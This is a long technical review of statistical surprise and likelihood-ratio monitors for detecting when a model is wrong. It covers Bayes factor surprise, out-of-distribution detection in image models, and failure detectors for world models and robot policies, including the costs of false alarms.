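The fair-coin model has the same surprise whatever the coin does, so it needs a rival more than most models. A simple one is a uniform mixture, which treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It gives any particular sequence of n tosses with k heads a probability of 1/[(n + 1) × C(n, k)], where C(n, k) is the number of sequences with that many heads. The fair coin gives the sequence (1/2)ⁿ, so the ratio is

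2ⁿ / [(n + 1) × C(n, k)]

| Tosses | Heads | Odds for the mixture over the fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 70 | 430 |
| 1,000 | 600 | about 20 million |

Sixty heads in 100 tosses looks a little suspicious, since a fair coin strays at least that far from an even split only about 6% of the time. But the likelihood ratio between the mixture and the fair coin is close to 1, which is no evidence either way. An alternative that predicted a bias of exactly 60% would have been favored over the fair coin by 7.5 to 1. The mixture does worse because it puts most of its probability on biases that fit the tosses badly. With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, this penalty hardly matters, and the evidence against the fair coin is overwhelming.

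The ratio also limits false alarms. If the model is right, the ratio averages 1 at every step, so it has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever passing 1,000, however long the monitor runs. The single-step alarm on the quiet floor raised about 23 false alarms in every 1,000 steps. The ratio's guarantee assumes that the whole model is right, including its noise. If the true noise has heavier tails than the model's noise, the ratio for a heavy-tailed alternative will eventually pass 1,000, whether or not the difference affects the robot's plans.

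The designer must also choose the alternatives before seeing the data. After any 100 tosses, an alternative that gave that exact sequence probability 1 has a likelihood 2¹⁰⁰ times the fair coin's. Theis (2024) points out in *What makes an image realistic?* that someone who tested for every specific sequence would reject them all. Averaging over the alternatives solves this. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so if their alternatives are weighted equally, the average likelihood equals the fair coin's and the ratio is exactly 1.

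### What it costs to have no rival

Suppose a worn wheel shifts the robot's average drift to the right by 0.32 spreads (a squared shift of 0.1), which is about 3 millimetres on the quiet floor. The designer accepts false alarms in 5% of tests and wants to detect the shift 90% of the time. A likelihood ratio designed to detect this shift needs about 86 steps. Entropy-centred surprise needs about 1,700 by the simplest calculation, or about 1,860 if the calculation includes the extra scatter the shift causes in the scores. At ten readings a second, the ratio takes about nine seconds and entropy-centred surprise takes about three minutes.

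The gap is large because the surprise score uses only the squared error. The shift moves the average reading by 0.32 spreads, but it moves the average of z² only from 1 to 1.1. Halving the shift would make the ratio test take four times as long and the surprise test about sixteen times as long. The difference is modest for large errors, with a shift of a whole spread taking about 9 steps to detect with the ratio and 30 with centred surprise.

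According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Theis also relies on, no test with the same false-alarm rate detects a fully specified rival more often than the ratio does. But this only holds for the rival that the designer specified. If the wheel pulled to the left instead, a test for a rightward shift would almost never raise an alarm. A test for both directions takes about 105 steps, a small increase for the added protection. Entropy-centred surprise is slow, but it responds to a shift in any direction and also to an increase in the spread.

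### Rivals that say the world has changed

A running ratio is slow to detect a failure that begins after the model has been right for a long time. On the quiet floor, a rival that predicts a pull of 1 centimetre loses half a nat per step on average while the wheel is sound, so after 10,000 steps it is about 5,000 nats behind. If the wheel then starts to pull by that amount, the rival needs about another 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes, to draw level. Engineers often avoid this by resetting the total to zero whenever it falls below zero, but this gives up the lifetime guarantee against false alarms. Another solution is to use a rival that allows for the wheel starting to pull partway through.

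Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, do this for an agent in a world that stays the same for long periods and then changes abruptly. Bayes factor surprise, one of the change-point measures of surprise, is the ratio

S = P(o | starting beliefs) / P(o | current beliefs)

If c is the chance of a change at each step, the probability that a change has just happened is

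γ = mS / (1 + mS), with m = c/(1 − c)

Liakoni and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian learning in such a world always mixes two updates. The agent gives weight 1 − γ to its old beliefs, updated in the ordinary way, and weight γ to new beliefs formed from only the latest observation.

Their example is a friend who walks to a café every day after work and starts to arrive earlier when a new bridge opens. Suppose her arrival time normally has a standard deviation of 5 minutes, a change happens on one day in 1,000, and the shift in her average arrival time follows a Gaussian centred on zero with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. One day she is 20 minutes early. That is about 450 times as likely if a change has happened as if it hasn't, which makes the probability of a change 31%. If she is 20 minutes early again the next day, the probability rises to 99.9%. For a friend whose arrival time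 normally has a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the first early arrival is only 0.9 times as likely with a change as without one, and the probability of a change stays below one in 1,000.

The exact calculation needs more memory with every observation, because the agent has to keep track of every possible time of the last change. Liakoni and colleagues therefore developed three approximations that use a fixed amount of memory. In their simulations, these performed about as well as methods that need much more computation.

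However, the score for a single observation can be a misleading alarm. An agent that starts with a uniform belief about a coin's bias gives the first toss a 50% chance of heads. Once it has learned that the coin is fair, it still gives heads 50%, so the ratio is 1. If someone swaps the coin for one that always lands heads, the first head also scores 1, and the score then falls below 1 as the agent comes to expect heads. The agent still notices the change, because the weight on a recent restart grows with each head. A monitor should therefore use the total probability of a recent change rather than the latest value of S.

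### Estimating noise and change together

Bayes factor surprise assumes that the agent knows how noisy its observations are. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, drop this assumption. Their learner tracks a quantity that changes randomly from step to step with variance v, observes it with noise of variance s, and has to estimate both variances. The learning rate, the fraction of each prediction error by which the learner corrects its estimate of the quantity, should rise with v and fall with s.

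Noise and real change both make outcomes harder to predict, so a learner can't tell them apart by the size of its errors, but it can by the order of the outcomes. A high outcome tends to be followed by more high outcomes if it came from a real change, and by a lower one if it came from noise. If v is the variance of the changes and s is the variance of the noise, the differences between successive outcomes have a variance of v + 2s, and the covariance between one difference and the next is −s. A learner that measures both can calculate v and s.

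Piray and Daw then disabled one of the two estimates by fixing it at a constant, so the learner attributed all the variation to the other. The table shows the effect for the values of v and s in their simulations. It uses a simpler calculation, in which each disabled learner adjusts its remaining estimate to match the variance of the differences.

| Noise, s | Change, v | Correct learning rate | Noise fixed at 1 | Change fixed at 0.5 |
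|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.31 |

When the noise rises from 1 to 3, the learning rate should fall from 0.50 to 0.33, but without a noise estimate it rises to 0.84. Losing one estimate therefore makes the learner respond in the wrong direction, as well as making it insensitive. Monitors can fail in both ways, by raising false alarms on gravel and by giving no alarm beside the hidden switch.

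Some evidence from animals supports this pattern. Piray and Daw discuss experiments in which healthy rats learned faster after a familiar sequence of signals and rewards changed. Rats with damage to part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in learning about rewards and threats, learned more slowly after the same change. The model predicts this result if the damage impairs the estimate of change.

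They also suggest that anxious people underestimate noise and so mistake bad luck for a change. In one study of 122 people, the more anxious participants were more likely to switch options after a loss. But an earlier, smaller study found no significant overall link between anxiety and learning rate.

McCoy and Lawson (2025), in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, tested the idea more directly. Participants repeatedly chose between two cups, one of which hid a coin more often. In each block of 135 choices, the better cup switched three or seven times, and the noise in the rewards was either low or high. Among the first 80 participants, noise increased switching after losses more in people with more anxious traits, as Piray and Daw would predict. In a preregistered repeat with 160 people, anxious traits instead affected how often people stayed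 with a cup after a win, and the effect depended on both the noise and how often the better cup switched. Anxious traits therefore seem to affect how people handle noise and change, but support for Piray and Daw's specific prediction is mixed.

Most people probably estimate both change and noise, but imprecisely. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* compared 70 participants, who mistook noise for change, with impaired versions of a Bayesian model doing the same task. Disabling either estimate completely did not reproduce the participants' behaviour. Making both estimates coarser, especially the one for noise, matched it best. The researchers had chosen the degree of coarseness to fit people's choices, so a good match was partly built in. But the coarse model also helped to explain the size of participants' pupils, which it had not been fitted to. Their pupils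 were larger when the model estimated more change and less noise.

### General-purpose rivals

A designer often can't predict how a model will fail. Research on image models has produced several methods for this situation, which are meant to detect pictures unlike those the model learned from. Such pictures include house numbers, to which models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned higher probabilities than to the photographs themselves.

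A monitor can also work without a rival model by treating surprise that is too low, as well as too high, as a warning. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) average the surprise over a batch of images and measure how far it is from the model's entropy in either direction. This helps because the image with the highest density can be one that the model would almost never produce. For example, if a model treats 3,072 pixel values as independent Gaussians, the image with every value at its mean has the highest density. Its surprise is 1,536 nats below the entropy, so a test that flags only high surprise would miss it.

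With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of batches. But it flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more kinds of object. A model trained on photographs of faces gave CIFAR images almost the same range of surprise as faces, so no threshold would have separated them. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge this as a fundamental limitation. The test would also miss every failure of the fair-coin model.

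A file compressor can serve as a rival for almost any image. A lossless compressor uses short codes for patterns it can exploit, so a compressed length of L bits corresponds to a probability of about 2⁻ᴸ. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, subtract this length from the model's surprise:

score = −log₂ q(x) − L(x)

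The score is high when a general-purpose compressor can describe the picture in fewer bits than the specialised model. Both terms are divided by the number of pixel values. A simple picture no longer counts as familiar just because it is simple, since the compressor also needs few bits to describe it.

Comparing the model with a compressor improved detection, but the gains varied widely. Serrà and colleagues report the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is guessing. For house numbers, this rose from 0.083 with raw surprise to 0.950 with the comparison. For CIFAR-100 it rose only from 0.58 to 0.74, and with a second type of model it barely changed, from 0.526 to 0.535. The choice of compressor also mattered. When a model trained on pictures of clothing had to detect handwritten digits, the probability was 0.997 with a recent compressor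 called FLIF but 0.49 with JPEG2000.

Later tests were less favourable. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, 2024) compared several methods on the same measure. Its typicality test scores single images by their distance from the centre of the model's internal space. One of its two ratio tests compares the model with a "background" model trained on corrupted images, and the other compares it with a general model.

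| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Typicality | Minus compressed length | Ratio to background model | Ratio to general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet photographs | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | Living rooms | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

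Subtracting the compressed length worked for house numbers but was worse than guessing in several other cases. Serrà and colleagues had reported 0.88 for TinyImageNet with the same compressor and a similar type of model, so the method seems to depend on details of the set-up. Typicality failed on house numbers because they happened to be as far from the centre as the familiar photographs.

Of the existing methods, only the ratio to a general model scored above 0.6 in every test. The ratio to a background model used the same principle with a different alternative and was among the worst, so taking a ratio is not enough without a good alternative. Osada and colleagues proposed treating complexity as a separate measurement instead of subtracting it. They learned which combinations of complexity and likelihood are normal for familiar images, and flagged unusual combinations. With one type of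 model, this scored at least 0.83 on every test for CIFAR-10.

### The ideal rival

Theis describes what all such methods approximate. The universal critic subtracts the Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length of the shortest program that produces the data:

U(x) = −log₂ q(x) − K(x)

A thousand tosses of a real fair coin have a surprise of 1,000 bits. Almost always, no program much shorter than 1,000 bits can print them, so U is near zero. A thousand heads have the same surprise, but a very short program can print them. If that program is 100 bits long, U is 900. Alternating heads and tails, or any other simple pattern, would give a similar result.

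The critic is still a likelihood ratio. Up to a constant, K(x) is the surprise of a mixture of all the probability distributions that a computer program can describe, with more weight on the simpler ones. This leads to a remarkable guarantee. If r is any of these rivals and w its weight in the mixture, then

U(x) ≥ log₂ [r(x)/q(x)] − log₂(1/w)

The critic does worse than the best rival by at most a fixed penalty, which is roughly the number of bits needed to describe that rival. The penalty becomes negligible with enough data, but with little data the critic can still miss a complicated failure. Theis gives the example of a generator that reproduces images from its training set. Describing this generator means describing every image it has memorised, so the penalty is large and a single output looks perfectly realistic to the critic.

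Nobody can build the critic, because no program can compute K(x) for all data. A compressor gives only an upper limit on K(x), since a shorter program might exist, so any real version tends to underestimate U. A clearly positive score is good evidence against the model, but a low score may mean that the compressor was too weak. For instance, if someone replaced the coin tosses with the binary digits of pi, a short program could produce them, but an ordinary compressor would find no pattern and the fair-coin model would seem fine.

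### When no rival describes the failure

Comparing a model with a limited set of alternatives can miss much simpler patterns. If a coin alternates perfectly between heads and tails for 1,000 tosses, the data favor the fair-coin model over a uniform mixture of biases by 25 to 1. Every model in the mixture assumes independent tosses, so its likelihood depends only on the number of heads, which is 500. The data would favor a model with an unknown probability that each toss differs from the last over the fair-coin model by more than 10²⁹⁷ to 1.

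A model that beats a bad alternative may also still be wrong. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the agent that considered only a 20% coin and an 80% coin favoured the 80% coin by a trillion to one. If it had also compared that coin with the uniform mixture, it would have favoured the mixture by about 4,300 to 1.

It therefore seems sensible for a designer to include many rivals, such as a steady pull, a wider spread, a sudden change and errors that each depend on the previous one. The penalty for including many is fairly small. With 1,000 equally weighted rivals, the right one starts 6.9 nats behind. The crude rival for the hidden switch gains 1.6 nats per step, so it would make up the difference in about five steps. The rival for a small shift of 0.32 spreads gains only 0.05 nats per step and would need about 140. But a longer list still covers only the failures that someone thought of.

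People can miss a failure for the same reason. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011), in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, had participants choose among six options about 500 times for small gains and losses. The chances of winning sometimes jumped, four times as often for the three red options as for the three blue ones. Participants who knew that jumps would occur generally detected them and could often judge how frequent they were. The researchers didn't tell the others about jumps, but did tell them to watch for features that the instructions left out. These participants saw the same kind of evidence but mostly attributed it to chance. Few noticed that anything had changed, and many thought red and blue were equally hard to learn. One kept choosing an option through a run of losses and explained, "I tried to be rational and stay since it was the good one." The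 groups overlapped, so experience with the game may have helped some of the informed participants.

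## How do surprise monitors perform in learned world models and robots?

Surprise monitors built on learned world models have detected many kinds of change with few false alarms, but mostly in simulations with little randomness. Robot arms are harder to monitor because the same starting situation can end in success or failure. Even a monitor that predicts failure well can do more harm than good, because its false alarms interrupt work that would have succeeded.

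### An alarm without a fixed threshold

*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor built on DreamerV2, a world model that learns from images. The monitor's score is state surprise, which here compares the compressed description z that DreamerV2 predicts from its history h with the one it forms after receiving the image x.

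The researchers didn't choose a fixed threshold for this score. They compared it with two other divergences that the same network can compute, and the alarm goes off when

KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] > KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|∅)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|∅,x)]

where ∅ is an empty history. The right-hand side measures how much the image alone improves on a prediction made from nothing. When all is well, the history predicts the description accurately and the left-hand side is small.

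The rule, which the paper calls the KL bound, is easiest to understand when the image completely determines the description. The last term is then zero, and the alarm goes off when

p(z|h) < p(z|∅)

This means the observation was less probable given the history than without it. The test is Bayes factor surprise with a threshold of 1, if the starting beliefs are what the model predicts from an empty history. In theory, comparing the two probabilities protects the test from some noise. For the lamp that shows one of eight colours at random, both probabilities are 1/8, so the test doesn't flag the colour.

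The noise doesn't cancel if its probabilities depend on the history. Suppose an agent turns a key in a lock that sticks 20% of the time. Its model correctly gives a shut door a probability of 20% with the history, but 50% without it, so the monitor raises a false alarm every time the lock sticks.

Other parts of the image can prevent this false alarm. If the agent can also tell from the history which of 64 places it is in, the whole image has a probability of 20% with the history and 0.8% without it. But the same margin can make the monitor miss a real failure. Suppose the model gives the lock a 1% chance of sticking, and the lock jams for good. A failed attempt still has a higher probability with the history (1%) than without it (0.8%), so the monitor raises no alarm.

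The paper's theoretical guarantee doesn't cover noise, because it assumes that state surprise is zero and that the history predicts the description perfectly. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues also acknowledge that the bound is an approximation, since KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

### Tests in games and simulated bodies

The researchers trained agents in a MiniGrid puzzle with a key and a door, in four Atari games and in four tasks from DeepMind Control, a set of physics simulations. They then changed the simulations, for example by making the cars in a road-crossing game invisible, breaking the door or lengthening a walker's thigh, and let each agent continue with its old policy. The main text gives the length of these tests as 300 episodes, while an appendix gives it as 50,000 steps.

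The researchers compared the KL bound with two other monitors. RIQN is an ensemble of five networks that predicts features of the next observation and accumulates its errors over time. PP-Mare compares the image the world model predicts with the one it reconstructs after receiving the real image. Both need a threshold, which the researchers tuned for each environment. The table shows the false-alarm rates in the unchanged environments.

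| Environment | KL bound | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | at most 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Atari (average) | at most 0.01 | at most 0.01 | 0.31 |
| DeepMind Control (average) | at most 0.01 | at most 0.01 | 0.28 |

The KL bound detected some changes almost immediately, including the invisible cars, but took an average of 53 steps to detect that a boxer could no longer use one arm. Its weakest results came from a simulated four-legged robot whose joints had become more heavily damped, with average delays of 90 and 113 steps for the two levels of damping. State surprise was also little better than guessing there, with an AUROC of 0.51 at both levels, and the other two monitors did no better. (AUROC is the probability that a random case that should trigger an alarm scores higher than a random case that shouldn't, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.)

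In the pole-balancing task, RIQN usually raised an alarm sooner than the KL bound, taking two to six steps while the KL bound took up to 52. But RIQN's false-alarm rate was as high as 68%, and a monitor that goes off this often will have short delays whether or not it is responding to the change.

### How random were the unchanged environments?

The low false-alarm rates may not show that the KL bound can cope with noise, because the unchanged environments probably had little randomness. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues don't report how random they were, but the physics in DeepMind Control is deterministic once an episode has started, and the MiniGrid key and door follow fixed rules. Some Atari experiments add randomness through sticky actions, but the paper doesn't mention whether its own did. In MiniGrid, state surprise also fell steadily during training, whereas much irreducible noise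 would have kept it high.

The results therefore show that the KL bound raises few false alarms in fairly predictable environments. This is still useful, since RIQN raised many in the same environments.

The researchers also treated added noise as a change the monitor should detect. In DeepMind Control, they began adding Gaussian noise to the observations at step 30. The KL bound detected strong noise within four steps on average, which is the right response for a model trained only on clean images. None of the experiments tested for false alarms under noise, which would require training the world model with the noise present and then checking that the monitor raises no alarms.

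Another test showed that the monitor can flag parts of an environment that are unfamiliar but unchanged. The researchers disabled the goal in the MiniGrid puzzle and counted only contact with the fake goal as new. The monitor's accuracy was 0.49, partly because it flagged ordinary views around the door. The agent had always walked from left to right during training, so it had rarely looked back through the doorway. When the researchers trained an agent from both sides, accuracy rose to 0.91.

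They call the extra alarms "technically correct" because the agent had never learned what those views looked like. This is reasonable, since the alarms revealed epistemic uncertainty, which might matter to a robot that had to turn back. But an operator would be wrong to take them as evidence that the building had changed.

### The same score as a reason to ignore an observation

An overlapping team (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) used state surprise for almost the opposite purpose in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*. They treat high surprise as a sign that a sensor is faulty and let the agent discard that sensor's readings.

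Their method calculates the surprise that each sensor would cause on its own. It then hides the sensors one by one, starting with the most surprising, and keeps the combination with the lowest surprise. The agent trains with randomly hidden sensors, so it can act on incomplete information.

The researchers tested this in driving and navigation simulations by adding noise, glare, flicker and other faults. In the driving tasks, they corrupted up to five sensors but always left at least one clean. The agent generally scored higher than the alternatives as more sensors failed. One alternative had also trained with some sensors hidden, but it could not choose which ones to hide.

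For agents with a single camera, the main method uses a different score, the error in reconstructing the image without any history. If this error is more than five standard deviations above normal, the agent ignores the image and acts on its own prediction. The team also tried state surprise for this purpose. With faults in 75% of the images, average driving scores stayed positive for all five kinds of fault. A classifier trained to recognise Gaussian noise scored higher on that noise, 572 compared with 242, but averaged between −188 and −578 on three of the other faults. The scores varied a lot, so small differences between them mean little.

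State surprise can support either response because, like Shannon surprise, it doesn't identify the cause. The table shows the consequences of each response when it is wrong.

| Cause of the surprise | If the agent stops or relearns | If the agent discards the observation |
|---|---|---|
| The world has changed | Correct response | It acts on an outdated prediction |
| A sensor is faulty | It stops needlessly or learns from bad data | Correct response |
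| A rare event that the model describes correctly | It stops needlessly | It ignores something that really happened |

Wrongly discarding an observation also hides evidence that the model is wrong. The agent chooses the inputs that agree best with its model, so surprise falls. For instance, if a car ignored the camera that showed new roadworks, its remaining inputs might all look normal.

The team briefly tested this kind of situation in Crafter, a survival game in which the agent had six views of the same scene. In one version, enemies attacked without appearing on the agent's danger map. The map would look normal, so an agent that prefers unsurprising inputs could favour it even though it was wrong. Scores still improved when the agent selected its inputs, but the researchers describe these tests as outside the main scope of their work.

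Comparing sensors can help identify the cause of a surprising reading. Suppose a robot has three sensors, each of which fails independently on one step in 1,000, while the world changes on one step in 10,000. If only one sensor gives a surprising reading, a fault in that sensor is at least ten times as likely as a change in the world. If all three give surprising readings on the same step, and a change would affect all of them, a change is about 100,000 times as likely as three separate faults. This calculation fails if the sensors share a weakness, such as a common power supply or lenses that fog up in the cold.

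### Waiting for a second violation

A monitor can also require several alarms in a row before it reacts, but this works less well when the world itself is random.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) uses this approach in an agent called WorldCloner. The agent's world model is a set of explicit rules, for example, that a locked door opens if the agent unlocks it with the yellow key. The agent decides that the world has changed if a rule fails n times in a row, or if its predictions keep failing in the same state for more than n visits. Balloch tried several values and chose n = 2 as a compromise between false alarms and missed changes.

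Suppose the lock sticks 20% of the time and the rule predicts only the usual outcome, an open door. If the attempts are independent, two in a row will both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. The first false alarm will come after 30 attempts on average, and there is a 97% chance of at least one false alarm within 100 attempts.

The table shows how a larger n affects the healthy lock and a deteriorated one that sticks half the time.

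| Failures in a row | Average attempts before a false alarm | Average attempts before detecting the worse lock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 6 |
| 3 | 155 | 14 |
| 5 | 3,905 | 62 |

A likelihood ratio uses the same attempts more efficiently. If it starts when the lock deteriorates and compares a 50% failure rate with a 20% rate, it will reach 1,000 to 1 in favour of the 50% rate after about 31 attempts. If the lock is healthy, the chance that the ratio ever gets that high is at most one in 1,000.

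False alarms can also damage WorldCloner's model. After an alarm, the agent starts learning again, and one observation is enough to change a rule. In Balloch's example, someone has changed the lock, so the agent deletes the rule about the yellow key and retrains on imagined experience. If the lock had only stuck twice, the agent could delete a correct rule. Balloch mentions sticky locks and allows a rule to have several possible effects with different probabilities. This is the right way to represent the lock, but the monitor would then have to test for a change in the failure rate instead of a single failed prediction.

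### Monitors for robot policies

Many newer robot arms use vision-language-action policies, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These policies often don't predict the next observation, so a monitor can't calculate that observation's Shannon surprise. Several monitors from 2026 instead try to measure the policy's epistemic uncertainty about what to do.

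Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make small random changes to a policy's weights and measure how much the chosen movements differ. The policy normally generates each movement from random numbers, so Lee and Har use the same numbers for every version to ensure that only the weight changes can cause disagreement. They compare this with sampling several movements from the unchanged policy, which mostly measures randomness in how it generates movements.

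The simulated tests covered 6,000 attempts at household tasks with altered positions, surroundings or objects. In a test on a real robot arm, a policy trained to put a green cup in a box had to handle a black cup instead. It succeeded 30 times and failed 20. The table gives AUROC for separating failures from successes.

| Method | Simulated tests (average) | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the weights | 0.866 | 0.862 |
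| Sampling movements | 0.814 | 0.803 |
| Entropy of sampled movements | 0.843 | 0.716 |
| Random network distillation | 0.736 | 0.948 |

Changing the weights worked better than sampling movements in all 12 groups of simulated tests, but on the real arm, random network distillation did best. It measures only how unfamiliar the situation looks, which may have been enough because the test involved one task and one new object.

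Sampling movements tended to give earlier warnings, on average 49% of the way through a failed attempt instead of 56%, although the two averages cover somewhat different groups of tests. *ReAP* (2026), which predicts failure from the robot's intended actions, similarly reports that monitors based on action uncertainty can warn early but are often less accurate.

Lee and Har did not test their method with irreducible noise in the environment, such as an object that slips unpredictably. In principle, the score should stay low if every version of the policy chooses the same movement, even if the result is random. But all versions are close to one trained policy, so they may all make the same mistakes, as members of an ensemble often do.

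### How much of a robot's failure is chance?

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, come closest to measuring this noise. Their monitor uses a policy's internal representation of the scene to measure how well the training examples cover similar scenes. They ran the policy three times from each of 500 starting situations in ten simulated tasks. The repeats let them separate chance from differences a monitor could have predicted.

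After the policy was trained on extra data, 44% of the variance in success was between repeats of the same situation, so a monitor given only the starting situation could explain at most 56%. Part of the variance between repeats arises because the policy generates its movements from random numbers.

Much of the remaining variance was between tasks. Keller and colleagues' scores identified tasks with little training data about as well as disagreement between two separately trained policies did, but a count of the training examples for each task did at least as well as any of the scores. Within a task, two versions of the new monitor predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the best-known disagreement score. These AUROCs are only slightly better than guessing, but random variation makes it hard to say how much better a monitor could have done.

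The researchers then created larger differences within each task, for instance by rewording the instruction or blacking out the camera on the robot's wrist. After these changes, the three AUROCs for predicting failure rose to between 0.75 and 0.79. The blackout reduced the policy's success rate to zero, so there was now a real weakness to detect.

A change can also be easy to detect without causing harm. Keller and colleagues found that mild camera noise raised the scores of monitors that read the wrist camera. These monitors separated noisy images from clean ones with an AUROC of about 0.82, but the policy's success rate showed no decline. They acknowledge that their experiments don't establish suitable false-alarm rates for whole attempts, or show that responding to an alarm would improve the outcome.

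### When acting on an alarm does net harm

Researchers often test failure monitors on tasks that the robot frequently fails. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026), which presents another monitor of epistemic uncertainty, uses nine simulated tasks with success rates between 30% and 70%. This gives researchers plenty of failures to study, but it makes alarms look more reliable than they would be on a robot that usually succeeds. Suppose a monitor detects 80% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of successful attempts. If the robot fails half the time, 94% of the alarms are correct, but that share drops to 14% if the robot fails 1% of the time.

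Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated whether responding to the alarms was worthwhile. They recorded two robot policies making 1,562 attempts at simulated tasks, and 262 of the attempts failed. They saved the simulator's state at regular intervals and restarted it from those points more than 128,000 times. After each restart, the policy either continued immediately or continued after a fixed recovery script had made the robot pause, release its grip if necessary and pull back.

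They also considered stopping the robot and starting again. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and that of a typical successful attempt at 0.1. A correct alarm saves the time the robot would have wasted before failing. A false alarm leads to a reset and another attempt, which may itself fail.

One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had barely moved for some time. On the first policy, it detected 88% of failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Each correct alarm therefore saved an average of 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets. Each false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, which cancelled the benefit of almost 14 correct alarms.

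This policy failed on 13.7% of attempts, so in 1,000 attempts the monitor would correctly stop about 121 failures and save 11 resets. It also stopped 7.25% of the attempts that would have succeeded, and these 63 or so false alarms would add about 78 resets. To break even, the monitor would have needed a false-alarm rate of no more than 1.01%. Even if it had recognised every failure immediately, the limit would have been only about 3%.

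Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested 15 combinations of monitor and setting. They applied five common measures of detection and timing to each, and 61 of the 75 results were favourable. But when they compared acting on the alarms with never intervening, acting was not clearly better in any of the 15 combinations. These monitors used movement, disagreement between sampled actions or a policy's internal representations rather than a world model's surprise, but the same comparison can be made for any alarm.

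A false-alarm rate of 1% may be especially hard for surprise monitors to achieve because they check every step. On the quiet floor, the single-step alarm goes off on 2.3% of steps when the model is right, so it would interrupt about 90% of 100-step attempts. To interrupt only 1% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per step. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues don't specify whether their rates are per step or per episode. A monitor with a rate of 1% per step would interrupt 63% of 100-step attempts if its false alarms were independent.

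When the researchers weakened a policy so that it failed more often, one monitor that read the policy's internal representations reduced costs in three of six evaluations. Responding to alarms with the recovery script, which is gentler than a reset, reduced their extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but the monitors still showed no clear benefit on the two stronger policies.

The best response also depended on the policy. For the first policy on the altered tasks, 14 of 66 failed attempts had at least one point from which continuing gave a reasonable chance of success. Allowing the recovery script as well raised this to 34. But for one of the weakened policies, 50 of 51 failed attempts had such a point when the policy continued, and only 43 did when it used the script alone. An alarm that triggers a recovery manoeuvre can therefore make things worse even when it correctly predicts trouble.

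Some of the good detection scores were also misleading. Every failure in these experiments lasted until the time limit, whereas successful attempts ended earlier. A counter that recorded only the length of each attempt therefore separated failures from successes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. When the researchers compared only the early part of each attempt, the AUROC of the monitor that checked for a lack of movement fell from 0.979 to 0.637. *EgoOddball* (2026), an audit of how researchers test such monitors, cites these results but notes that a running robot may legitimately use elapsed time. However, the counter can identify a failure with certainty only after every successful attempt would have ended, and stopping the robot at that point saves little time.

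*RESCUE* ran all its experiments in simulation and doesn't count broken objects or injuries, which makes false alarms look relatively worse. The monitor that stopped 7.25% of successful attempts would break even if each failure also caused damage equivalent to about 0.6 resets and a correct alarm prevented that damage. Many more false alarms could therefore be acceptable for a robot that might drop a glass than for one that might only run out of time.
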